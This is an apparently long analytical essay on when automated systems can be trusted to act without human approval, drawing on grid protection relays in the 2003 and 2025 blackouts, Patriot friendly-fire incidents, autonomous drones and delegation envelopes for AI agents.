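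Its other findings explain how the grid reached a state that the relay settings didn't suit. In 1999, FirstEnergy lowered the minimum voltage it would accept around Cleveland and Akron. It disclosed the change to the federal regulator, and nobody challenged it. At the same power, a 5% lower voltage reduces a distance relay's reading by about 10%, so accepting a lower voltage also lets every such relay get closer to tripping. Companies in the region did not consistently share their planning studies, and some of their models of the grid contained inaccurate data. At 15:48, 18 minutes before Sammis-Star tripped, PJM knew that the line might become overloaded. PJM and MISO, the neighbouring coordinator responsible for FirstEnergy's area, had no effective procedure for handling a problem that one of them saw in the other's territory.

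The three tree contacts also undermined the assumption that lines fail independently. In calm weather and with properly trimmed trees, those three lines would have been extremely unlikely to trip at random within half an hour. They failed together because they shared a cause, as three relays with the same wrong rule would.

### A margin in the rule

Regulators responded by limiting how sensitive relays may be to load. NERC's board approved *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008) in February 2008, and FERC approved it in March 2010, more than six years after the blackout. The owner must meet one of thirteen criteria for each end of a line. Under the first, the relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating. Engineers check this at 85% of normal voltage and a load angle of 30 degrees. The relay must still detect every kind of fault.

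Suppose the 345 kV line in the example is rated at 1,000 MVA. Its relay may then reach at most 119 × 0.85/1.5, or about 67 ohms, at 30 degrees. The zone that reached 70 ohms would break the rule, so its owner would have to shorten it. But a relay set just inside the limit would still trip at the overload's 64 ohms, because 1,500 MVA at 90% voltage means 167% of the rated current. On a line rated at 1,200 MVA, the limit would be about 56 ohms, and the same load would not trip a relay set within it.

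The standard gives operators more margin before a relay disconnects an overloaded line, but it can't guarantee that a line without a fault stays connected. Disconnecting the line may be right at some level of overload, because a conductor that carries too much current for too long heats up, sags and can be damaged.

Like heavy load, a power swing can mislead a relay. After a disturbance, generators in different parts of a grid can speed up and slow down against each other for a few seconds before they settle. Voltage and current swing with them, and a relay can respond as if there were a fault. FERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings Reliability Standard* reports that the 2010 order also directed NERC to require relays that can distinguish such swings from faults, and to have companies retire relays that can't where necessary. Engineers had understood both overloads and swings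 long before 2003, but a rule requiring every owner to allow for them came only in response to that year's blackout.

### Four to six wrong operations in a hundred

Relays also make plain mistakes, which the industry calls misoperations. NERC tracks the misoperation rate for each of its regions, dividing the number of misoperations by the total number of times protection systems operated (ReliabilityFirst, *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment*, 2025). In the last quarter of 2025, WECC, the reliability body for the western grid, counted 53 misoperations against 1,223 operations, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* gives a rate of nearly 6% for 2024 in the region of MRO, another of these bodies. That was the lowest rate in six years, and Bernhagen projects a similar one for 2025.

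In most of these errors, the relay acts when it shouldn't. Unnecessary trips are by far the largest category in the NERC data, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*, and most misoperations involve line protection. The predominance of unnecessary trips fits a preference for tripping when in doubt, though it may also reflect how many harmless disturbances a relay experiences for each real fault.

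The 4 to 6% rate leaves out all the hours in which a relay correctly did nothing, so it doesn't mean that relays are wrong 5% of the time. A single needless trip also usually does little harm. Near-perfect accuracy when relays act is not why people accepted them, and someone assessing an AI system shouldn't assume that it was.

A more serious limitation is that the rate counts each operation separately. Two regions with the same 5% rate could face very different risks if one region's wrong trips happen singly on quiet days and the other's happen together on a strained grid. Misoperations have made most cascading outages worse, according to a reliability report quoted by Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

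### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout of continental Spain and Portugal involved a different kind of protection, which saves equipment by disconnecting generators when the voltage gets too high. Many generators help hold the voltage down while they run by absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that swings back and forth without doing useful work. When one of these generators disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the voltage rises for the others.

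ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by the association of European grid operators, gives the times of the main steps in the blackout. At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation disconnected near Granada. Nineteen seconds later, 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz, and a second after that, 928 MW disconnected across five provinces. By 12:33:21, every alternating-current line from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. The blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years and the first caused by rising voltage.

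Some protection devices involved in the Iberian blackout did not meet the requirements, so it is not a clear example of a disaster caused by machines working as specified. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that overvoltage protection at some plants had thresholds below the required level, so those plants disconnected too early. Others tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a short spike pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) counts at least ten disconnections that did not meet the requirements, and adds that investigators could not establish why most of the early trips happened. According to the trade site Digital Substation, some plants measured the voltage away from their grid connection point.

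However, a grid operator and a plant owner could each have followed the rules and still set off a cascade together. Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV for short periods, whereas the common European limit is 420 kV. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. As Power Magazine points out, this left little or no margin between the highest voltage the grid could legally reach and the voltage at which a generator could legally disconnect.

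When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls, and automatic devices disconnect customers to restore the balance. Power Magazine reports that these devices worked as designed in both countries but did not prevent the collapse. Their designers had planned for falling frequency, but the problem that day was rising voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

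The industry's scale for classifying incidents has a similar gap. Spain's voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds, according to the extract from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026). The scale records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so by that measure Spain had none before the blackout.

### Correct parts in a failing whole

In a hypothetical area supplied by three parallel lines, each line carries 900 MVA and has a relay that trips above 1,300 MVA. A tree touches one line, and its relay disconnects it. The other two lines now carry 1,350 MVA each, so their relays trip as well. All three relays have followed their settings, but the area has lost its supply. If four lines had shared the same 2,700 MVA, the three left after the first trip would have carried 900 MVA each and stayed connected. Testing a single relay on a bench could not reveal this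 difference, because its settings are the same in both cases.

A relay's environment includes the other relays. In 2003, each line that tripped added current to neighbouring lines, and in 2025, each generator that disconnected raised the voltage at those still connected. Engineers can make a single relay's task fairly closed by defining it with two measured quantities and a limit, but the grid as a whole remains open.

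Grid planners do look beyond single devices. Their standard check, called N-1 security, is whether the grid would survive the loss of any one element. Digital Substation notes that the Spanish grid had passed this check all morning. Czechia had a smaller incident on 4 July 2025, which began with the kind of single loss that the check covers. According to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026), a broken wire took out a 400 kV line, generation then fell unexpectedly in one part of the system, and overloads grew from there.

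A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to check, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. So planners have to choose which combinations are plausible enough to check, and shared causes such as untrimmed trees or a common factory setting can make a seemingly implausible combination likely.

### Who controls the surroundings

The third test is whether one body can keep the environment from changing while the rule is in force. North America's grid is more controlled than most environments, with a regulator, mandatory standards and an industry organisation that investigates failures, but its overseers are still losing track of some of what people connect to it.

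Data centres are the current example. NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss* warns that large amounts of this voltage-sensitive load can drop off the grid during faults that the protection clears normally. The relay correctly disconnects the faulty line, but the fault briefly lowers the voltage, and data centres over a wide area may respond by disconnecting themselves. Generators then produce more power than is being used. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW at once in 2025, and many other drops exceeded 100 MW.

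NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) records that the organisation has analysed numerous such losses since 2022 and that planning studies did not predict them. In April 2026, the board approved an alert listing essential actions. The alert went to the companies that own, plan and run the grid, not to the data centres. NERC has since proposed a new category, the "Computational Load Entity", which would bring some of the largest sites under mandatory standards.

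A relay that an engineer set correctly ten years ago may therefore have the wrong settings today, even if nobody has touched it. A finding that the environment is closed needs an expiry date, or at least someone with the duty to notice new arrivals and the power to make them follow the rules. On the grid, that power has tended to come after the first failures.

### Closure gaps in open-ended AI tasks

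Much less is settled in advance for a software agent than for a protection relay. Armesto and Kolb (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of Intent* that many failures of deployed AI systems come from acting on the wrong task, on inadmissible evidence or without authority, even when the answer is good. Their paper contains no experiments, and both are executives of a company that develops such systems, so it is more useful for its definitions than as evidence.

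An open task can be described by four closure gaps: what exactly the user wants, which evidence the agent may rely on, which methods it may use, and whose authority it acts under. Each gap is the probability that nobody has specified that point well enough for the action in question. If each point independently has a 95% chance of being settled, the chance that all four are settled is only about 81%. To reach 99% overall, each would need about 99.75%.

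They hypothesize that more thinking doesn't close such a gap. If an agent is working from an outdated travel policy, more thinking will only produce better arguments for the wrong booking. The 2003 blackout gives this hypothesis some support, since the relays' speed helped a decision based on an incomplete rule to spread faster.

The proposed remedy is a delegation envelope, a set of actions that an institution approves in advance. Inside the envelope, the agent acts alone. At the boundary, it asks first, and outside the envelope it hands the matter to a person or does nothing. For example, given the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting," the agent may use the current booking, the current company policy and airline data less than 15 minutes old. It may place a hold on a new fare and draft a message if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same and the extra cost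 is at most 200. It may not buy the ticket without approval.

Often an agent can only estimate whether an action is inside the envelope. In that case, Armesto and Kolb require a minimum probability that all four conditions hold, and this minimum must not fall as the action becomes more severe. The action threshold F/(F + M) behaves similarly, rising with the cost of a false action if the cost of a missed one stays fixed. But their minimum applies to a different probability, that the action is authorised, and they acknowledge that an authorised action can still be a mistake or follow from a bad policy. The agent's estimate can also be badly calibrated, and someone may learn to manipulate it.

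They suggest a measure that a buyer could use before relying on such an envelope. The buyer rephrases a request without changing its meaning and checks whether the agent's permitted actions change. If the first wording permits ten actions, and the second permits eight of those and two others, then four of the twelve actions in either set have changed status, so the stability is 1 − 4/12, or 67%. Such an agent's limits depend partly on how its user words a request, whereas a relay's settings do not.

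Without an envelope, the rebooking task fails all three tests. The agent's inputs can include any email, web page or document, so nobody can list them all, and some may contain false information or an attacker's instructions. No law determines the right itinerary from those inputs, because it depends on what the traveller would accept and what the vendor meant. The airline, the vendor and the traveller's employer change their arrangements without consulting each other.

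The envelope fixes some of these failures better than others. Inputs are the easiest to restrict, because the company can name three sources and block everything else. It can replace part of the missing law with conditions that a program can check, such as the cabin and the price. It mostly can't control the surroundings. It can keep its own travel policy fixed, but the airline will go on changing its fares and the vendor may move the meeting again. Since the company can't prevent such changes, it limits the harm they can do by letting the agent hold a fare but not buy one. A similar envelope for security work might let an agent disconnect a suspicious computer from the network but not delete its data.

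Even a well-drawn envelope has the relay's weakness, because permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. In Armesto and Kolb's example, a person may draft payments and may approve payments, but may not do both for the same payment. They therefore add a condition on the whole sequence, which can cover its order, its accumulated risk and whether later steps prevent earlier ones from being undone. A company can enforce that condition when it can see the whole sequence. But suppose forty agents at different companies each hold a seat on the same flight. Every hold may be within its agent's envelope while the flight fills up with holds for passengers who may never travel, and none of the companies can see that from its own records.

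## Check that the target can be told apart: missile defence

A rule can cover every situation and still do harm if the system applies it to the wrong object. The rule "Shoot down incoming missiles and leave friendly aircraft alone" covers both cases, but a person or machine must still work out which one has appeared on the radar. The third check, target clarity, is how reliably the sensors allow them to do that. The Patriot, an American air defence system that entered service in the 1980s, is a useful case because several investigations examined its mistakes.

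### How a Patriot battery sorts objects

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of a US Army handbook, the radar detects and tracks an object, which is then assessed as unknown, friendly or hostile. If the object is assessed as hostile, the computer in the control station can send a launch command.

Labelling an object means judging both what kind of object it is and whose it is. Its speed and path are usually enough to identify the kind. A ballistic missile comes down steeply and very fast along a predictable arc, while an aircraft usually flies slower and flatter and can turn. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal, are harder to recognise because their path down towards the radar can resemble that of an aircraft coming in to land.

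The battery checks whether the object is friendly using IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq in 2003 used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment is silent too.

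The Patriot can then fire in either of two modes. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with the system on and off since the late 1970s, describes them in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, a form of supervised mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. If the crew does nothing, the system may fail to fire at a real threat in semi-automatic mode, or fire at something that isn't a threat in automatic mode. Switching modes doesn't help the radar tell a missile from a jet, because both modes depend on the same labels.

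The Patriot's automatic mode came from an older system called Safeguard, which was built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. Hawley recalls that the Army at first advised against using automatic mode at all. Crews turned to it in the 1991 Gulf War because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and too complicated for a person to direct each step.

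### The easier task of a ship's gun

The Phalanx gun avoids much of this sorting because it engages only fast objects closing on the ship at short range. The short range helps because a circle with a 2 km radius has 1/2,500 the area of one with a 100 km radius, so it is likely to contain far fewer aircraft at any moment.

The object's course also becomes more informative as the object gets closer. Suppose a friendly jet will pass 1 km to one side of the ship. At 20 km, its heading differs by only about 3 degrees from that of a missile flying straight at the ship. At 2 km, the difference is 30 degrees, which is hard to confuse with a direct approach.

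This clarity leaves the gun little time to act, since an object travelling at 300 metres per second covers the last 2 km in less than seven seconds. The rule also doesn't distinguish friendly objects from hostile ones. A friendly aircraft flying fast and straight at the ship would meet the rule just as a missile would, so the gun's safety depends partly on friendly pilots not flying that way.

### Two friendly aircraft over Iraq

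During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general role against aircraft, but they could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

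Patriot missiles also shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that as the jet began its descent, its path met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria were very broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Patriot crew's screen showed a missile of this type coming directly towards them, and the IFF challenge got no response. The crew fired, killing both men on board the Tornado.

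The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also thought that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

Several safeguards were missing at once. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could issue Mode 4 challenges, but nobody had loaded its Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so headquarters could not give the crew a wider picture of the airspace. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis, points out that this left the battery with only Mode 4 out of the three means of identification it had on paper.

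The second aircraft shot down was a US Navy F/A-18. According to Hawley, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. Commanders had kept the launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado, but the batteries were still in automatic mode. When an officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently intending only to prepare, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker near the expected target, found no missile there and homed in on the F/A-18.

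A 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, instead says that an operator approved the system's recommendation without checking it. The two accounts differ on how much the crew decided but agree on the misidentification.

The Defense Science Board named three shortcomings behind the friendly-fire incidents:

- Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly. Training exercises had already revealed this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
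- Air defence systems did not share and match their information well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The Patriot's procedures, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks, not the conditions in Iraq. Operation was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust it.

It recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support them. It also recommended that the military repair Mode 4 and set up safe return corridors, which are agreed routes for friendly aircraft. A corridor makes aircraft easier to identify without improving the radar, because an aircraft's position is evidence of whose it is until an enemy learns the route.

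*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which hit friendly aircraft. Operational tests had already shown that the system misclassified objects, but software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem.

Eleven engagements are too few to give a stable rate, and the average combines labels with different records. Ten engagements were against targets labelled as ballistic missiles, and nine of those targets were ballistic missiles. The only engagement against a target labelled as an anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. Anyone assessing a similar system should ask for each label's record separately.

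### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The coalition made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days in which Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. When real targets are this rare, even a very accurate system can be wrong about most of the objects it flags.

Let h be the number of real missiles, d the share of them that the system recognises, n the number of friendly flights and f the share of those flights that it mistakes for missiles. The share of flagged objects that are hostile is then

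hd / (hd + nf)

Suppose the system recognises all nine missiles, so d is 1. If it mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights produce about four false targets, and 69% of the flagged objects are hostile. If it mistakes one in 1,000, there are 41 false targets and only 18% of flagged objects are hostile. In that second case, the system is right about 99.9% of friendly flights and still wrong about four out of five objects that it flags. (The 18% here is the share of hostile objects and matches Hawley's 18% of friendly ones only by coincidence.)

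Ordinary faults can easily produce such error rates. Suppose 1% of friendly flights fail to answer the IFF challenge. That makes 410 silent friendly flights, so only about 2% of the objects that fail to answer would be missiles. If 1% of those silent friendly flights also follow a missile-like path, the combined error rate is one in 10,000. If the battery is near an airbase and returning aircraft descend towards it, perhaps 10% of the silent friendly flights follow such a path, and the error rate rises to one in 1,000 with equally good equipment.

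Counting one chance of error per flight also understates the Patriot's accuracy, because several batteries might track the same aircraft. About 60 Patriot units were deployed, and the board estimated that they could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If each unit had one chance to misjudge each flight, there would be about 2.5 million chances, and one error per million would still produce two or three false targets. The Patriot may therefore have been extremely accurate per observation and still had a friendly-fire rate that the Army found unacceptable.

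The formula fits the Tornado case better than the F/A-18 case. A false track caused by interference doesn't begin with a friendly aircraft, so the number of such tracks needn't grow with the number of flights. But when more aircraft are flying, an interceptor fired at a false track is more likely to home in on one of them.

Firing at every flagged object can be better than never firing, even when few of the objects are hostile. With two aircrew in each jet and 28 people on the ground at risk from each missile, the earlier threshold for firing is about 7%. If 18% of flagged objects are hostile, or nine missiles among 50 objects, firing at all of them would kill up to 82 aircrew in 41 jets, while letting the nine missiles through would kill 252 people.

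But an anti-radiation missile is aimed at a radar, not at a barracks. If only two people near the radar would die, the threshold for firing rises to 50%, so firing is right when 69% of flagged objects are hostile but not when 18% are. A working second means of identification would be better than either policy, since it would spare most of the aircrew without letting more missiles through.

### The same machine under heavy attack

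The next table changes only what is in the sky and keeps the system the same. The first row uses the figures from Iraq, and the other two are hypothetical. All three assume that the system recognises every real missile.

| Setting | Missiles | Friendly flights | Hostile share at 1 error in 1,000 flights | Hostile share at 1 error in 10,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 9 | 41,000 | 18% | 69% |
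| Heavy attack, busy sky | 900 | 41,000 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Heavy attack, few friendly flights | 900 | 500 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |

The Patriot's automatic mode suits a heavy attack, when nearly everything the system flags is a missile and holding fire to check each object could let many missiles through. In Iraq, a slower procedure could have given nearly the same protection, at least against nine missiles spread over a month, and the automatic mode exposed tens of thousands of friendly flights to error.

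The second row also shows that a higher hostile share does not by itself make friendly crews safer. The share rises from 18% in Iraq to 96%, but there are still 41 false targets. Switching automatic mode off to protect the crews would now mean accepting the damage from hundreds of missiles. Friendly losses are rare only in the third row, because there are few friendly aircraft to hit.

How clearly a target can be told apart therefore depends on the setting as well as the sensor. The setting determines how many friends resemble the target, how often their identification works and how many real targets there are. If an enemy has no anti-radiation missiles, every object with that label is a false target, however good the radar is. This is why the British inquiry wanted criteria suited to Iraq. Narrower criteria can miss real missiles, though. If they reduced the false targets from 41 to four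 but also missed one of nine missiles, about two thirds of the flagged objects would be hostile, and one missile would land.

Armies already vary permission to fire with the conditions. A U.S. Army manual (2020) describes three levels, from "weapons hold", the most restrictive, through "weapons tight" to "weapons free". Commanders generally order weapons hold when the threat is low or many friendly aircraft are nearby. They may relax it when the threat is high or they are certain no friendly or neutral aircraft are in the area. Different levels can apply at the same time to different weapons, threats and parts of the sky. But every level allows firing in self-defence, which is what those who fired on the Tornado believed they were doing.

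The Patriot's own rules have a similar gap, because they depend on how the system classifies the target. A later Army manual quoted by Brookings allows crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, to reduce friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and they typically use automatic. The distinction is sensible in principle, since crewed aircraft are the objects most easily confused with friendly aircraft. But the Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile, so the manual-only rule would not have covered either one.

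### When the recogniser has learned its target

Engineers had written down the criteria that the Tornado met, so investigators could identify them and judge them too broad. A learned recogniser has no such list to inspect, so a buyer has to rely on tests.

The mix of objects in a test can make a recogniser look much better than it will be in use. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of fuel tanks and other objects, and the recogniser correctly classifies 99% of each. In that test, 99% of the objects it flags as fuel tanks are fuel tanks. If a drone then uses it over a town where the camera picks up one fuel tank and 500 other objects, it will mistake about five of the others for fuel tanks, so only about one in six flagged objects will be a fuel tank. A buyer needs the rate of false recognitions per object or per hour of flight, measured in surroundings like those where the system will be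 used.

Current drones in Ukraine differ in how much recognition they have to do. In the simplest arrangement, a pilot chooses the target and the drone follows it for the last part of the flight. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones*, a summary of New York Times reporting, describes one such model, the Bumblebee, which can complete its attack after jamming has cut off the pilot. It only has to track the target the pilot chose, rather than find one among hundreds of objects, though the pilot may have misjudged the target.

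A Russian drone that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had a harder task. The main account is Andrew Kramer's New York Times report, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once close, it chose its exact target itself, most likely propane tanks that it had been trained to recognise. It hit a wall on the way and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two other people.

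The evidence for autonomy is fairly strong, although most of it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who are on one side of the war. Wreckage from this attack and others in the city contained small Nvidia computers, and the drones had no antennas that would have let a pilot steer them. The module from this drone was unencrypted, so officials could examine the stored images of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of target the drone was to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its product, but this doesn't support the account of what the software did.

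Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts consider these the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told Kramer, more narrowly, that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her wording fits better, because people chose the petrol station and left the final choice within it to the machine.

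The recogniser's accuracy can't be judged from this strike, because the drone crashed before reaching the tanks. Better accuracy might have helped little, since even a perfect recogniser of propane tanks would still have been attacking a petrol station in a city. If engineers score each flight only by whether the system mistook something else for a tank, this one may count as free of recognition errors, even though three people died. Telling the target from other objects, noticing who is standing near it and choosing a lawful target are separate tasks.

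Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that the drone had been trained in virtual reality. Arthur Holland Michel of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted by Brookings, argues that a battlefield will always vary more than the data used to build and check a weapon.

Supporters of such weapons reply that ordinary shells and unguided bombs have no means of recognising a target, so even an imperfect recogniser is an improvement. Opponents fear that a drone is more likely to confuse civilians with fighters without human intervention. Both can be right, because a recogniser could be better than unguided artillery at telling civilians from fighters and still be worse than a pilot with a clear picture.

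Drones can also attack with almost no target recognition. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a one-off test about two years earlier, in which ten drones flew towards the front line near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The targets were clear only on the assumption that everything in the area was hostile. A surrendering soldier, a medic or a civilian who had stayed behind would have made that assumption false, and the drones had no instruction to spare them.

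Defences against drones can use place and time more carefully. In the U.S. Army manual, staff track when friendly drones launch and where they will operate, and can set up restricted zones around those areas. According to the manual, commanders may also let troops fire more freely at small, slow drones than at helicopters. The same doubt about identity can justify different rules because shooting down a friendly helicopter kills its crew, while shooting down a friendly drone only destroys equipment.

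### Targets that imitate one another

Friendly aircraft resemble missiles by accident, but an enemy can also send as many decoys as it can afford. An error rate measured before the enemy started using decoys may be useless afterwards.

Firing at decoys can leave a battery without interceptors for real missiles. A Patriot launcher holds four interceptors of the older PAC-2 type, so a battery with eight full launchers has 32. Suppose nine missiles arrive mixed at random with 91 decoys that the radar can't tell from them, and the battery fires one interceptor at each object. It will run out after engaging about three of the nine missiles. A launcher holds sixteen of the newer PAC-3 type, so the same battery would have 128, enough for all 100 objects. More interceptors can therefore compensate for poor target clarity when the false targets are decoys, but when they are friendly aircraft, more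 interceptors only let the battery shoot down more of them.

Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, as reported by Brookings, suggests that uncrewed systems should use "tactical patience", approaching a possible threat for a better look even at the risk of being destroyed, since nobody is on board. If such a system wrongly holds fire, the only loss may be the machine, so it can be set to fire only on much stronger evidence. A Patriot battery, by contrast, has people beside it and troops to protect, and its missiles and their targets approach each other so fast that a better look may come too late.

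## Check whether a person could do better in the time available

Whether anyone can take a better look before acting depends on how the decision window compares with the review time, the time a competent person needs to understand the case, decide and get the order to the machine. Dividing one by the other gives the time ratio:

time ratio = decision window / review time

If the ratio is below one, nobody can properly approve each action, even if the manual requires it, so the choice is between delegating the decision and not having the system. If the ratio is above one, approval is possible, but a person won't necessarily decide better than the machine.

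### Working out the ratio

Suppose a ballistic missile will land in two minutes, and an interceptor must launch at least 30 seconds before impact. That leaves 90 seconds to launch it. The other times in this table are also illustrative.

| Decision | Window | Review time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One missile, operator at the screen | 90 seconds | 20 seconds | 4.5 |
| Twenty missiles at once, same operator | 90 seconds | 400 seconds | 0.2 |
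| One missile, approval from a distant headquarters | 90 seconds | 180 seconds | 0.5 |
| Short circuit on a power line | 0.1 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.01 |
| Overload on a line with no fault | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 3 |
| Deleting a storage volume before the disk fills up | 6 hours | 10 minutes | 36 |
| 200 such deletions in a day, one reviewer | 8 hours | 33 hours | 0.24 |

Whether a person could do better than an automated system against a given missile in the time available depends on how many others arrive with it and who has to give permission. Hawley, who is generally wary of the Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that a mass attack by ballistic missiles clearly requires something close to full autonomy. Operators who insisted on checking each shot could be overwhelmed.

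The third row has a real counterpart. After Patriot missiles hit two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. On paper, the order only added a human approval, but Hawley says that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get one, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of use. No more ballistic missiles came, so the order did no harm.

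A person is far too slow to respond to a short circuit on the power line but may have time to deal with an overload. The relays that tripped overloaded lines in August 2003 therefore took over some decisions that didn't need a machine's speed. But operators can use the available time only if they know about the problem. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so much of that time passed before its operators knew they had a decision to make.

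Better displays or earlier warnings can raise the ratio of time available to time needed. Cutting the review short doesn't, because a proper review still takes just as long. ARI's proposed minimum of five seconds between a lethal recommendation and the attack would be enough only where a competent person can do a proper review in five seconds. The Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported that soldiers using Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected Hamas members in Gaza, often spent about 20 seconds on a target. According to Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, the magazine's sources described the human role as a "rubber stamp" even though the system was wrong in as many as 10% of cases. A strike on a person's home doesn't require a decision within 20 seconds, so the shortage of time came from how the army organised the work.

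### When a review is worth having

A reviewer can stop mistaken actions but can also stop correct ones. Let p be the probability that a flagged object is a real target, c the share of false actions that the reviewer stops, and v the share of correct actions that the reviewer wrongly stops. With F and M as the costs of a false and a missed action, review reduces the expected loss when

c(1 − p)F > vpM

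In the Iraq example, a system flagged nine missiles and 41 friendly jets, with 28 people at risk from each missile and two aircrew in each jet. A reviewer who stops half of the mistaken shots saves 41 aircrew. If that reviewer also wrongly stops one shot at a missile, 28 people die on the ground, and the review saves 13 lives overall. With two wrongly stopped shots, 15 more people die than would have died without the review.

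A reviewer who agrees with nearly everything the machine proposes will stop few shots, whether correct or mistaken. If c is only 10%, the review saves about eight aircrew, and a single wrongly stopped shot outweighs that benefit. The case for human approval therefore depends heavily on c, which can't be inferred from the fact that a person is assigned to approve shots.

### The dangerous middle ground

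People are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right. Hawley's study of the Patriot shootings began with a general's question about how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect operators to stay highly alert through long, uneventful shifts. Operators also lose track of the situation when the machine does most of the work, and have to work out what is happening before they can judge whether to step in.

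Review time includes the time an operator needs to rebuild their understanding of the situation. The same operator, tracking the same missile on the same screen, might need 20 seconds to check a track they have followed from the start, but two minutes if their attention has drifted. With a 90-second window, the ratio of available time to review time falls from 4.5 to 0.75.

Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" of automation. The machine is not reliable enough to run unattended, but its crew is too detached from the work to intervene at short notice. The Patriot's automatic mode made intervention harder because it gave operators few points at which to influence what it did.

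After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army put less experienced people in the control stations and trained them less, as if automation had made the job easier. Hawley argues that it made the job harder, because operators have to know how the machine reaches its decisions to recognise a bad one. The training was largely rote drills, so the crews became as poor as the software at handling unfamiliar situations. He says that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The official requirement was "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined, and the Army could meet it by having somebody sit at the console.

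An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the officer who didn't abort the interceptor that hit the F/A-18. Hawley attributed the recommendation to hindsight. The officer had seconds to override a system that the Army had taught its crews to trust.

Hawley's account is one insider's testimony, but he had described most of these problems in a 1992 working paper, so he isn't relying on hindsight. He can't say how many false actions operators prevented. Investigations rarely cover crews that correctly stop a shot at a friendly aircraft, so the true value of c for Patriot crews is unknown. The Army changed its training after 2003, and crews now practise questioning the machine's labels. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests, mainly when events didn't follow the script.

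### Experiments on automation bias

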